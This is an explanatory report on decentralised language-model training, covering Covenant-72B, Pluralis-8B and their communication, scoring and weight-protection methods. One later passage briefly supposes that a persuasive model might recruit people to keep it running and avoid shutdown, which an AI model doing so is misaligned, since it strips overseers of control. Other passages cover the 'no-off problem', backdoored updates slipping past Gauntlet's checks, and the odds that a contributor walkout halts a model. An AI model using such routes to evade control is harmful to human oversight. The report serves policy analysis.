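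Stopping Apertus would be even harder than stopping gpt-oss-120b, because deleting every copy of the weights would not be enough. Anyone with the data, the code and about $15 million could train the model again, with or without the original safety filters. A government could realistically prevent that only by controlling large clusters of chips. *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* (Ibrahim, 2026) points out that both criminals and defenders can use open models like Apertus. The danger is small for now, since Apertus is weak at programming and attackers can download much stronger models, but it would grow if a public project released a fully open frontier model.

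## Training across the internet with open participation: Covenant-72B

In March 2026 the start-up Covenant AI announced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that at least 70 participants had trained together over the internet. While the makers of Apertus had a national supercomputer, Covenant AI relied on strangers, whom a cryptocurrency network paid for the use of their chips. Participation was *permissionless*, meaning anyone who followed the protocol could join without an owner's approval. A month later the company fell out with that network, and the dispute showed how much of the system still depended on a few people.

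### Why training needs constant communication

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. In each step the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, and the software calculates how to adjust every weight to reduce the errors. The result is a gradient, a list with one number for each weight.

To speed up training, developers usually give many machines each a full copy of the model and a different share of each batch. The machines must average their gradients before each update, or their copies would drift apart. Data centres have cables fast enough to make this practical.

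Home internet connections are far too slow for the gradient exchanges used to train large models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days. The model needed some 235,000 exchanges, so training would take about 5,000 years.

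The problem is only somewhat smaller for Covenant-72B. At 32 bits per number, a gradient for 72 billion weights is 288 GB, which would take almost 11 hours to upload over a home connection. The chips at each node (a participating computer or group of computers) took about 40 seconds to calculate one step.

### DiLoCo: communicating less often

DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, lets each node train alone for many steps before it communicates. Every node starts a round from the same shared weights $\theta$. Node $r$ takes $H$ ordinary training steps on its own text, ends up with weights $\theta_r$, and shares only the net change:

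$$\Delta_r = \theta - \theta_r$$

The nodes average these changes over all $R$ participants and use the result to update the shared weights:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Delta_r, \qquad m \leftarrow \beta m + \bar{\Delta}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,(\bar{\Delta} + \beta m)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the update, and the momentum $m$ is a fading total of past changes that keeps the updates in a steady direction. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, there is no momentum, and a weight starts at 0.50. One node moves it to 0.46 and another moves it to 0.52. The net changes (old weight minus new) are 0.04 and −0.02, which average 0.01, so both nodes begin the next round with 0.49.

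Douillard and colleagues found that nodes could take up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cuts traffic 500-fold, with only a small loss of quality. But quality falls as more nodes take part. According to Epoch AI, going from one node to eight lowers quality as much as losing a third of the computing power would. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computing as a centralised run to reach the same quality.

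Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1 in 2024. Up to 14 nodes trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging 8-bit updates. Nous Research trained Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, with DeMo, a method in which nodes communicate after every step but send only a small part of each update. Both projects admitted only approved participants.

### SparseLoCo: sending less each time

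Covenant AI's researchers combined the two ideas in SparseLoCo, which Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, describe. Nodes still train alone and calculate the net change $\Delta_r$, but then each one compresses it:

$$u_r = \beta e_r + \Delta_r$$

$$\hat{\Delta}_r = Q(\text{Top-}k(u_r))$$

$$e_r \leftarrow u_r - \hat{\Delta}_r$$

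$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\hat{\Delta}_r$$

The node adds its new changes to $e_r$, a record of what it has not yet sent. It divides the sum into blocks of 4,096 values and picks the $k$ largest in each block, regardless of sign. The function $Q$ rounds each of those to one of four levels. The node sends the result and keeps everything else, including the rounding errors, in $e_r$. Every node then applies the same average, so their copies of the model match again.

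Keeping this record, a technique called *error feedback*, preserves small changes that point the same way every round. Suppose a value must reach 1 to be among the largest in its block, and a weight's change is 0.3 every round. Covenant-72B uses $\beta = 0.95$, so the record grows to 0.3, 0.585, 0.856 and then 1.113, and the node sends the accumulated change in the fourth round.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) say in *Covenant-72B* that this allows heavy compression "without information loss", which is slightly too strong. The record fades by 5% a round, so a steady change can never build up in it to more than 20 times its own size. In the example, a node would never send a steady change of less than 0.05.

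Error feedback also replaces DiLoCo's momentum. When Sarfi and colleagues added compression to DiLoCo and kept the momentum, the results were much worse. They think the momentum kept repeating the few large changes left after compression. Like momentum, the record in $e_r$ accumulates past changes, but the node removes the largest ones from it each time it sends them.

They compared the methods on a model with 512 million parameters and eight nodes. Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better:

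| Method | Size of each update | Exchanges | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of values | 17 MB | 163 | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% of values | 5 MB | 163 | 2.79 |

The version that sent 3.12% of values almost matched ordinary training with about 890 times less traffic, but the advantage depends on the settings. In small tests with 16 nodes, sending 1.56% of values did slightly better than DiLoCo when nodes communicated every 15 steps (a loss of 2.76 against 2.77) and worse when they communicated every 50 steps (2.92 against 2.87). Covenant-72B also sent 1.56% of values, but it used up to 20 nodes and communicated every 30 steps, an interval between those two. Nobody has trained a second 72-billion-parameter model without compression to measure how much the compression affected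 the result.

### From 288 GB to 2 GB

For Covenant-72B, each node sent 64 of every 4,096 values. Each took 14 bits: 2 for the rounded value and 12 for its position, since 12 bits can label 4,096 places. Sending all the values at 32 bits would take

$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 32}{64 \times 14} = \frac{131{,}072}{896} \approx 146$$

times as much data. The 288 GB update therefore shrinks to about 2 GB. Because nodes also communicated only once every 30 steps, each one uploaded about 4,400 times less than in ordinary training. The 32-bit baseline is generous, since many systems already use 16-bit gradients, and against those the compression is about 73-fold.

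Most of the 14 bits record positions. In theory, about 7.4 bits per value would be enough to record the positions, which would raise the compression to about 219 times, but Lidin and colleagues found that such an encoding took too much extra work.

Every node also has to download the other nodes' updates, and the published figures are inconsistent. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds a round on average, with nodes uploading at no more than 110 megabits per second and downloading at no more than 500. At those speeds, uploading 2 GB takes 143 seconds and downloading 19 other updates takes about ten minutes. If they meant megabytes, the download would take 75 seconds, which is much closer to the reported average. The nodes would have needed connections of about 4 gigabits per second, which are normal in a data centre but rare in a home.

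Each round of Covenant-72B's run had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were working about 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1.

### How Gauntlet scores contributions

INTELLECT-1's organisers could choose participants they trusted, but in an open network some people are likely to send useless updates, copy somebody else's or try to ruin the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Gauntlet, the system Covenant AI used to deal with this, in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. They first tried it on a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

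Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) compares it to Bitcoin, but participants earn its currency, TAO, by contributing AI models and evaluating other people's. Bittensor consists of many "subnets", each with its own task and rewards, and Covenant-72B ran on Subnet 3. A *validator* there scores the nodes as follows:

1. **Submission.** Each node uploads its update to its own online storage during a short time window. The validator ignores anything early or late.
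2. **Quick checks.** The validator checks that the file has the right format and compares a few of the node's weights with its own. A node more than about three steps out of line fails. In the 2025 version, each failure cuts part of the node's score by a quarter, so five in a row leave 24% of it.
3. **Usefulness.** For a random sample of nodes, the validator measures how much the update improves the model on a random sample $D$ of text:

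$$\text{LossScore}_r = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - s\,\Delta_r, D)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $s$ is a small step size. The score is positive for a helpful update and negative for a harmful one.

4. **Original work.** Each node receives its own portion of text to train on. An update should improve the model more on that portion than on other text. If it doesn't, the node probably copied its update or skipped the work.
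5. **Ranking and payment.** Raw scores vary widely from round to round, so the validator uses a rating system designed for multiplayer games, which needs only the order in which nodes finish. The best nodes' updates go into the model, and the ratings determine how much TAO each node earns.

The 2025 version squares the scores before dividing the rewards. If ten chips working together earn a score of 10 and ten separate chips earn 1 each, the group gets 100 units and the separate chips get 10 in total. This discourages people from registering the same hardware many times, but it also favours large operators.

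Gauntlet limited the damage from faulty updates to Covenant-72B by scaling each one relative to the median size, so that nobody could dominate the average by sending enormous numbers. With 20 updates of similar size, a single bad one would make up about a twentieth of the total.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious node may escape detection, or do harm once before its score falls. A subtle attack is probably the greater danger, because the usefulness test measures average improvement on ordinary text. An update that produced this improvement and also planted a backdoor could score well.

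### The run

The nodes trained Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM, a public collection of web text. In each round, an average of 24.4 nodes submitted updates, and Gauntlet used the updates from an average of 16.9 nodes, with a cap of 20. With this surplus, another node could quickly replace one that dropped out. The figure of 70 participants is a minimum because it counts blockchain registrations, which can change hands.

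Few people could join, because each node had to hold the whole model and so needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips or the equivalent. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the rental cost at about $50 an hour and argues that the run was permissionless in its protocol but not in practice, since "almost no one can join". Cruz works at Macrocosmos, which is developing a rival method on Bittensor, but the objection is fair. Someone who joined for a month would have spent about $36,000 and made a profit only if the TAO they earned was worth more than that.

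The total cost was modest for a model of this size. At the average level of participation, training on 1.1 trillion tokens takes about 5,500 rounds, or 81 days without interruptions. Renting the nodes whose updates Gauntlet used would cost about $1.6 million at Cruz's price, or $2.4 million with the other nodes included. Renting chips to train the larger Apertus model would cost about $15 million, but its makers used almost 14 times as many tokens.

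Lidin and colleagues compare the model with others on standard tests:

| Score in % | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was trained | Internet | Internet | Internet | Data centre | Data centre |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
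| General knowledge (MMLU) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| Completing everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Working out what a pronoun means (WinoGrande) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B is clearly the best of the three models trained over the internet. Psyche Consilience scored close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, so it had learned almost nothing that the test measures. Covenant-72B scores higher than the two models trained in data centres on some tests and lower on others.

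These data-centre models are old. Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in July 2023, and K2 dates from 2024. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but may seem "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

The comparison isn't controlled either, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, because the models differ in their data, tokenizers and training recipes. On MMLU, Sarfi and colleagues report only 61.1% for a version of the 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, which is below both K2 and LLaMA-2-70B. Covenant AI ended the main training with 14 billion tokens of better data, about a quarter of it instructions and answers, which probably accounts for much of the later lead. The results show that training over the internet can produce a competent model, but they don't show that it matches training in a data centre on the same data.

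### What stayed central

| Part of the system | Who controlled it | Effect of losing it during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which updates to use | The validator | Nodes would not know which updates to combine, and their copies would drift apart |
| Exchanging updates | Cloudflare, whose storage service every node used | Nodes could not get one another's updates |
| Registration and payment | The Bittensor blockchain | New nodes could not join, and nobody would be paid |
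| Software and training decisions | Covenant AI | The run might continue, but nobody would be responsible for fixing it |

Each node downloaded the updates and averaged them itself, without a central server, but every node had to use the validator's list. Bittensor allows several validators to score the same nodes, yet in the 2025 version of Gauntlet, the validator with the most TAO at stake supplied both the list and the saved copies of the model that new nodes needed. Lidin and colleagues described this as a simplification that later versions could remove. They also accepted that the system could be no more reliable than its cloud provider.

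Covenant AI's staff had to intervene during training. They extended the training schedule because fewer nodes took part than expected. When progress stalled late in the run, they reduced the scaling factor for the shared updates from 1 to 0.65, which helped. They also carried out the final chatbot training themselves, outside the network. In Kryś and colleagues' terms, this reliance on the company's staff is operational centralisation.

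Payment in TAO is another shared cause of failure. All the nodes have similar bills, so a crash in TAO's price could drive many of them away on the same day, and a few spare nodes would not help much.

### The break with Bittensor

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, about a month after announcing the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of personally controlling the network. Three people have to manage upgrades to Bittensor jointly, but Dare said Steeves effectively controlled this group and made changes whenever he liked.

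Dare also said that Steeves had cut off new TAO to Covenant AI's subnets, removed the team's power to moderate its own community channels, and sold large amounts of tokens to pressure the company. Steeves, who had co-written the 2025 paper on Gauntlet, did not address these claims in his first replies. He wrote that the departure would lead to the first Bittensor subnets that "run headless", without an owner.

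Outsiders can't easily settle who was right. Unchained reports that a website publishing material from whistleblowers traced 38 of 41 network upgrades to infrastructure that Steeves controlled. The site appeared the day Dare announced his exit. Dare also had a financial interest. He sold about $10 million worth of TAO within hours of the announcement, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The currency lost 15% of its value in two hours.

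BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, says that volunteers restarted all three of Covenant AI's subnets from the published code, and suggests this proves Dare wrong about decentralisation. The restart is good evidence that the software could outlast its developer, but weak evidence about whether one person controls the network, because volunteers could also restart a subnet under a dominant founder.

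Subnet 3 also soon stopped doing what Covenant AI had built it to do. TAO Daily, a site for Bittensor enthusiasts, reports that Steeves replaced the old system with a contest called Teutonic, which began on 13 April with a 0.9-billion-parameter model. Competitors now try to improve the current best model instead of combining their updates every round, and whoever holds the top place receives all the subnet's rewards.

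Steeves promised a trillion-parameter model, and BlockEden.xyz reported that the run would take place in May. The models published since then are much smaller. The contest produced dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, by greyAll, describes a larger model that still had random weights, so its training had not begun.

Covenant AI said it would continue its work elsewhere, and its researchers were still revising the SparseLoCo paper in July. The team and the network both survived the split, but neither has released a successor to Covenant-72B. Bittensor has proposed making subnet owners lock up their tokens for months or years to keep their voting rights. That might discourage sudden departures, but it would also give more power to those who already hold the most TAO.

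### How far open training can grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training had been growing about fivefold a year. The largest decentralised runs still used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the largest frontier models, such as Grok 4. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

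Epoch AI doubts that they will, although it expects the technical problems to be solvable. The harder task is to gather enough chips, and it uses two precedents to judge how many a network might attract:

- **Folding@home** is a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it performed $2.43 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second. A hundred days at that rate comes to about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, enough to train a model like GPT-4.
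- **Bitcoin** miners own about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre drawing about a gigawatt, which could train a model with $3 \times 10^{27}$ operations, enough for the frontier in 2025.

Both comparisons are too favorable to open training. Folding@home could give each volunteer a largely separate piece of work, while nodes that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates. Bitcoin's machines can't train AI models, so the figure shows only how much people will invest when a network pays them well.

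Allowing for longer training runs, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their current size. It suggests that the current growth could last three to six years, but at the current rate of 20 times a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Frontier training would grow almost 100-fold in that time and would still be about 20 times larger than decentralised training. Epoch AI therefore looks right to conclude that decentralised projects won't catch up this decade.

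The runs of 2026 support it. At six operations per parameter per token, the rough totals are:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | No |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | No |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | Yes |
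| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ | No |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ | Yes |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs, but Epoch AI already knew about it in December 2025, and its total compute falls within the range Epoch AI gave for earlier runs. If compute had kept growing 20-fold a year, there would now be a run of about $10^{25}$ operations. One slow year doesn't prove that the trend has ended, but if frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the gap between these runs and the frontier has widened.

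Parameter counts can also be a poor guide to the scale of a training run. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about 1/700 as much computing, because Cruz ran it for only two days on 48 rented chips, as a test of the system.

The more important change in 2026 may be who can take part in training. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 nodes, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days. This was possible because the network split the model across the nodes, so none had to hold all of it.

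### After the developer left

Covenant-72B's weights remained available after the break with Bittensor. Covenant AI published them under the Apache 2.0 licence, and anyone whose hardware has enough memory can run them. Another group could train a similar model from the public code and web text for a few million dollars. It could not reproduce Covenant-72B exactly, because participants could alter the training software and nobody recorded precisely what each of them did.

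During training, the system could survive losing almost any node, but not the validator, Cloudflare or Bittensor. As with Apertus, the next version depends on a funded team choosing to train it. Covenant-72B's next version also depends on enough chip owners finding the rewards worthwhile.

Covenant AI could correct the shared model during the run by changing the software or the training schedule. Now that the run is over, each holder can correct only their own copy.

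The model was also much easier to stop before it was finished than it is now, because nobody can recall the released weights. Cloudflare could have closed the accounts, the validator could have stopped publishing its list, and whoever controlled Bittensor's upgrades could have cut off the payments. A government could have pressured any of them.

Future networks may remove some of these controls, and Epoch AI points out that rules enforced through large data centres would then not cover the models those networks train. For now, this affects only models well behind the frontier. Regulators who want to keep some control over larger runs should pay attention to the storage companies and validators, which are easier to find than dozens of anonymous nodes.

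## A model that no participant holds in full: Pluralis-8B

Every node that trained Covenant-72B held a complete copy of the model, so each one needed at least eight expensive chips. The start-up Pluralis Research trained its 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, over the internet in May and June 2026 using a system called Agora, which instead splits a model into pieces that each fit on one graphics card. Pluralis also wants to keep contributors from ever collecting all the pieces. That would make a model easier to lose than one that anybody can download, and possibly harder to stop.

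### Seven stages

A language model passes text through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token and outputs an altered list. Agora divides the 32 layers of Pluralis-8B into seven consecutive stages. The "head" holds the first six layers and the table that turns tokens into numbers. Five "body" stages hold four layers each, and the "tail" holds the last six and produces the predictions.

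A *worker* is a program on a machine with a graphics card, and it holds one copy of one stage. A *trainer* holds no weights and needs no graphics card. It carries data between workers:

1. The trainer sends a passage of text to a worker in the head stage.
2. The worker returns its results, called activations. The trainer forwards them to a worker in the next stage, and so on until the tail compares the model's predictions with the real text.
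3. The trainer goes back through the same workers in reverse order. Each one calculates how its own weights should change and returns the signal that the stage before it needs.
4. Once the workers in a stage have together processed 2,048 passages, each updates its weights.

Trainers give more work to faster workers and skip any that don't respond. Each trainer handles one passage at a time, so Pluralis ran about 745 trainers at once to keep every stage busy.

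A worker deletes its intermediate results as soon as it has sent them on, and recalculates them on the return trip. This makes workers easy to replace, but the return trip has to go through the same workers, because another worker's copy of the stage would have slightly different weights. When Pluralis used random routes for the return trip in a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the model's loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

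### Compressing the signals

For each passage of 4,096 tokens, a stage has to send 5,120 numbers per token. At 32 bits each, that comes to

$$4{,}096 \times 5{,}120 \times 32 \approx 671 \text{ million bits}$$

Sending this over a 200-megabit-per-second connection, the slowest Pluralis accepted, would have taken more than three seconds. A typical body worker needed less than a third of a second to process the passage, so it would have spent most of its time waiting.

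Agora makes the signal about 100 times smaller by limiting what each layer can add to it. All stages share a table $U$ of about 51 directions. Agora writes each layer's output weights $W$ as

$$W = ZU^\top$$

and trains only $Z$, so whatever a layer adds is a mixture of the same 51 directions. The sender subtracts the parts of the signal that the receiver already has, then transmits 51 amounts per token instead of 5,120. The receiver can rebuild the original exactly, much as two coordinates are enough to locate a point in a room if everyone knows it lies on the floor.

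No information is lost in transmission, but the model is less flexible. It has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an uncompressed model of the same shape would have about 12 billion.

### Keeping copies of a stage in agreement

Each stage has several workers that update their weights separately, so their copies gradually diverge. Averaging all the weights after every step would overload a home internet connection, so the workers in a stage average a different 5% of their weights every 20 steps. At that rate, they average each weight once every 400 steps.

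Training continues while a round of averaging runs in the background. Suppose a weight is 0.50 when the round starts, the average turns out to be 0.48, and the worker has meanwhile moved its own copy to 0.53. Replacing 0.53 with 0.48 would throw away the worker's recent progress, so Agora adds only the difference between the average and the starting value:

$$0.53 + (0.48 - 0.50) = 0.51$$

A new contributor downloads a saved copy of its stage, which is usually out of date. For 400 steps it only receives averages, and for another 100 it processes text without influencing the other copies. At roughly 50 seconds a step, the 500 steps take about seven hours.

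### The public run

Training lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and covered 500 billion tokens. According to *Agora*, the paper Pluralis published in July, 330 contributor nodes belonging to 176 operators took part, though only about 60 could participate at once. Including repeats, contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times.

The run was "permissionless" in that anyone with a suitable graphics card, 80 GB of system memory and a fast enough connection could apply, but Pluralis decided how many could take part. It received applications from 612 IP addresses and admitted 208 of them. It turned most requests away because the run was full.

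The network processed about 170,000 tokens a second. Relative to its chips' theoretical speed, it was 63% as efficient as a centralised baseline, a Llama model of similar size on a cluster of H100 chips. The comparison is rough because the models and chips differed, but the result is good for machines scattered across the internet.

The final training loss was 2.41. Pluralis also trained a version in a data centre for 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and its loss was only slightly lower, so the unreliable machines seem to have done little harm. The comparison doesn't measure any harm from the compression, because both versions used it. Pluralis trained the model to test the system and did not aim for leading performance.

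In separate tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, Pluralis made workers fail during averaging. Learning slowed markedly while fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed each round, and recovered once the faulty workers had left. Agora's workers therefore shut down if they fail two of any three consecutive rounds. The 85% threshold may well differ for larger models.

### What still depended on Pluralis

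Pluralis acknowledges that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". It controlled four essential parts:

| Part | Pluralis's role | Effect if Pluralis had withdrawn it |
|---|---|---|
| The Authorizer, a single service that admits nodes, assigns their stages and renews their credentials | Ran it | Nobody new could have joined, and existing credentials would have expired |
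| Head and tail stages | Supplied every worker | Training would have stopped at once |
| Averaging | Supplied every node that combined the weights | Copies of each stage would have drifted apart |
| Checkpoints in cloud storage | Saved and hosted them | New contributors could not have obtained a stage |

Pluralis also kept four workers in each body stage, which brought its total to 44. The head and tail provided 30% of the pooled computing power. If Pluralis's body workers used equally fast chips, the company supplied more than half of that power.

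It also had workers in all seven stages, so it held the whole model. The paper's general claim that "no single party ever possesses the full weights" describes the design better than it describes this run.

### Making stolen pieces useless

Even in a network without such a company, a contributor could repeatedly leave and rejoin under new names, collecting different stages until they had all seven. Pluralis sees this mainly as a commercial problem, because nobody needs to pay for a model they can run themselves. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes a way to keep a model usable only inside the network that trained it, so that contributors can share the income. The code and training data could still be public.

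Their method keeps changing the weights in ways that cancel out. Let $A$ be the weights at the end of one stage and $B$ those at the start of the next. At regular intervals, the two stages use a random matrix $T$ and its inverse to make the changes

$$A \leftarrow AT, \qquad B \leftarrow T^{-1}B$$

and then delete $T$. The model behaves as before, because $AT \times T^{-1}B = AB$.

Suppose $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, 6 and 5, with a product of 30. Doubling $A$ and halving $B$ gives 12 and 2.5. Then multiplying $A$ by five and dividing $B$ by five gives 60 and 0.5. Each pair still multiplies to 30, but someone who multiplies the 12 from the earlier pair by the 0.5 from the later one gets 6.

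The protection rests on several assumptions. Most participants must be honest, and any attacker must control only a small share of the nodes. The network has to assign stages at random and make newcomers wait until at least two changes have passed. If an attacker controls a share $p$ of the nodes, and each of $S$ stages has $R$ copies, the chance of collecting a matching set during $N$ changes is roughly

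$$(N-2)(3pR)^S$$

as long as the result is small. For an attacker with a fixed share of the nodes, doubling the copies of each stage in a seven-stage model makes theft $2^7 = 128$ times as likely. More copies protect the model against loss, but they also make it easier to steal.

Long and colleagues tested the idea only in simulations on single machines. Ten thousand changes had almost no effect on the predictions of two small models, the larger of which had 1 billion parameters. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed responses by about 3%. To imitate a theft, they combined layers taken from a model at different times. The combined model performed no better than an untrained one, and repairing it by further training took at least 60% of the computation needed to train from scratch.

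That would be a serious obstacle for a thief who wanted a model that cost $100 million to train, but a much smaller one for a thief who wanted a model the size of Pluralis-8B. Repeating the run's $3.08 \times 10^{22}$ operations on H100 chips, at $2.50 an hour per chip and 40% of top speed, would cost about $54,000, and 60% of that is $32,000. A cleverer attack might need less. Long and colleagues note that anyone who saw the same text cross a boundary at both times could work out the missing matrix, though they think a network could easily prevent this.

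The published settings for Pluralis-8B include no such changes to the weights, so the public run did not test the method.

### One missing stage stops the model

A model split in this way works only while every stage is available. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) points out that such a network needs several copies of each stage so that the model stays complete when members leave.

Suppose each node is available with probability $a$ and each of $S$ stages has $R$ copies. The chance that at least one stage is missing is

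$$1-\left(1-(1-a)^R\right)^S$$

With nodes available 70% of the time and five copies of each of seven stages, this gives

$$1-(1-0.3^5)^7 \approx 1.7\%$$

or about six days a year in total. A complete copy works alone, so users of a downloadable model lose access only if every copy is unavailable:

| Number of copies | Split model: at least one of seven stages missing | Downloadable model: every full copy unavailable |
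|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.8% | 30% |
| 2 | 48.3% | 9% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 0.0006% |

The table's comparison favors the split model, because five copies of each of its seven stages take 35 nodes. If each node held a full copy instead, all 35 would practically never be unavailable at once.

The calculation assumes that nodes fail independently and are equally reliable, that nobody reassigns a node to fill a gap, and that the trainers and coordinating services always work. Reassignment would lower the figure, while a common cause that disabled the whole network 2% of the time would raise it to 3.7%. Independence is doubtful in practice, since many contributors left at the same moment about two thirds of the way through the Pluralis-8B run. The loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps, helped by the four Pluralis workers in each body stage.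 The head and tail had several copies each, but all depended on one company.

The constantly changing weights would also make backups harder. If every live copy of one stage were lost, last week's backup would no longer work with the other six stages. The network would need backups of all seven stages from the same moment, and anyone who obtained the full set would have the model.

A model this small doesn't need to be split once training is over. At 16 bits per weight, Pluralis-8B takes up about 17 GB, which fits on any contributor's graphics card. Publishing the weights would preserve the model far better than any network of partial copies, but it would leave contributors with nothing to sell.

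### Can anyone switch it off?

Kryś and colleagues argue that governments can fairly easily stop ordinary open-weight models at scale by going to the owners of large chip clusters. A true peer-to-peer network, whose members coordinate directly, could train or run a model with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". The danger would be even greater with AI systems that act on their own, including those designed to run without an owner.

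In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Alexander Long of Pluralis calls this same problem the most significant long-term risk of this kind of training. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but a network keeps running as long as enough nodes stay online. To stop it, members would have to withdraw at about the same time, even though they could earn money from a valuable model by staying, and others would be drawn to replace them. A sufficiently persuasive model might even recruit people to keep it running.

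Long sees one possible way to stop a dangerous training run. If a network only spot-checks its members' work, outsiders could pay to derail the run by joining and submitting bad updates. Better checks would prevent ordinary sabotage, but they would also block this method and might leave only physical measures, such as cutting communications.

An obvious reply is that contributors can stop a network by leaving. This is easier than it sounds, because only one stage has to lose all its copies. But contributors don't choose their stages, so a boycott would empty one only by chance. With five copies of each of seven stages, if half the members left at random, the chance of stopping the model would be

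$$1-(1-0.5^5)^7 \approx 20\%$$

If 80% of the members left, the walkout would have a 94% chance of succeeding. With fifteen copies of each stage, a walkout by half the members would succeed only about once in 5,000 attempts.

Newcomers could also replace contributors who leave. Pluralis-8B had far more applicants than places, and it survived the sudden departure of many contributors. A mass departure is a good way to end a project that has become unpopular or unprofitable, but a dangerous model might be neither. Contributors' ability to leave also doesn't make the model shutdownable, because no accountable party could order them all to do so.

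Long nevertheless argues that such networks would reduce the overall risk, because their data and training methods would be public, smaller countries could take part, and nobody could strip out a model's safeguards without the agreement of many others. The last point is an advantage over published weights, which anyone can fine-tune in private. The transparency argument is weaker, because Long and colleagues admit in the 2026 paper that their method would "prevent the ability to inspect or disable model weights" and could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules of use, but they don't explain how the group would overrule members who profit from the model.

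The danger is still mostly in the future. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider fears of lost oversight exaggerated because only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier training. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI says in the same article that the internet is too slow and unreliable for decentralized training at that scale. Pluralis-8B shows that ordinary internet connections can support a moderately large training run. *Agora* calculates that these connections become less of an obstacle as models grow, since doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computing. The shortage of chips remains the bigger obstacle.

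### Goertzel's case for decentralisation

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who is building a decentralised AI network with colleagues at SingularityNET, thinks central control is the greater danger. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he criticises two plans for handling AI that helps to build better AI. Anthropic wants the option of a verified international pause. Goertzel objects that a pause would work only if advanced AI needs large data centres that inspectors can watch, and that Anthropic admits there isn't enough time to set up the inspections. OpenAI wants the United States to lead and to favour defensive uses. Goertzel replies that anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its defensive behaviour, and that whoever deploys the model decides what it does.

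Goertzel's alternative is Hyperon, a system that combines neural networks with logical reasoning and could run on many ordinary machines with no central owner. No single company or army would set its goals, and wide participation should give it more diverse and compassionate values. Goertzel doesn't claim that decentralisation is automatically safe. The link between democratic control and ethical AI is still a hypothesis, as it was in Goertzel's earlier *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021).

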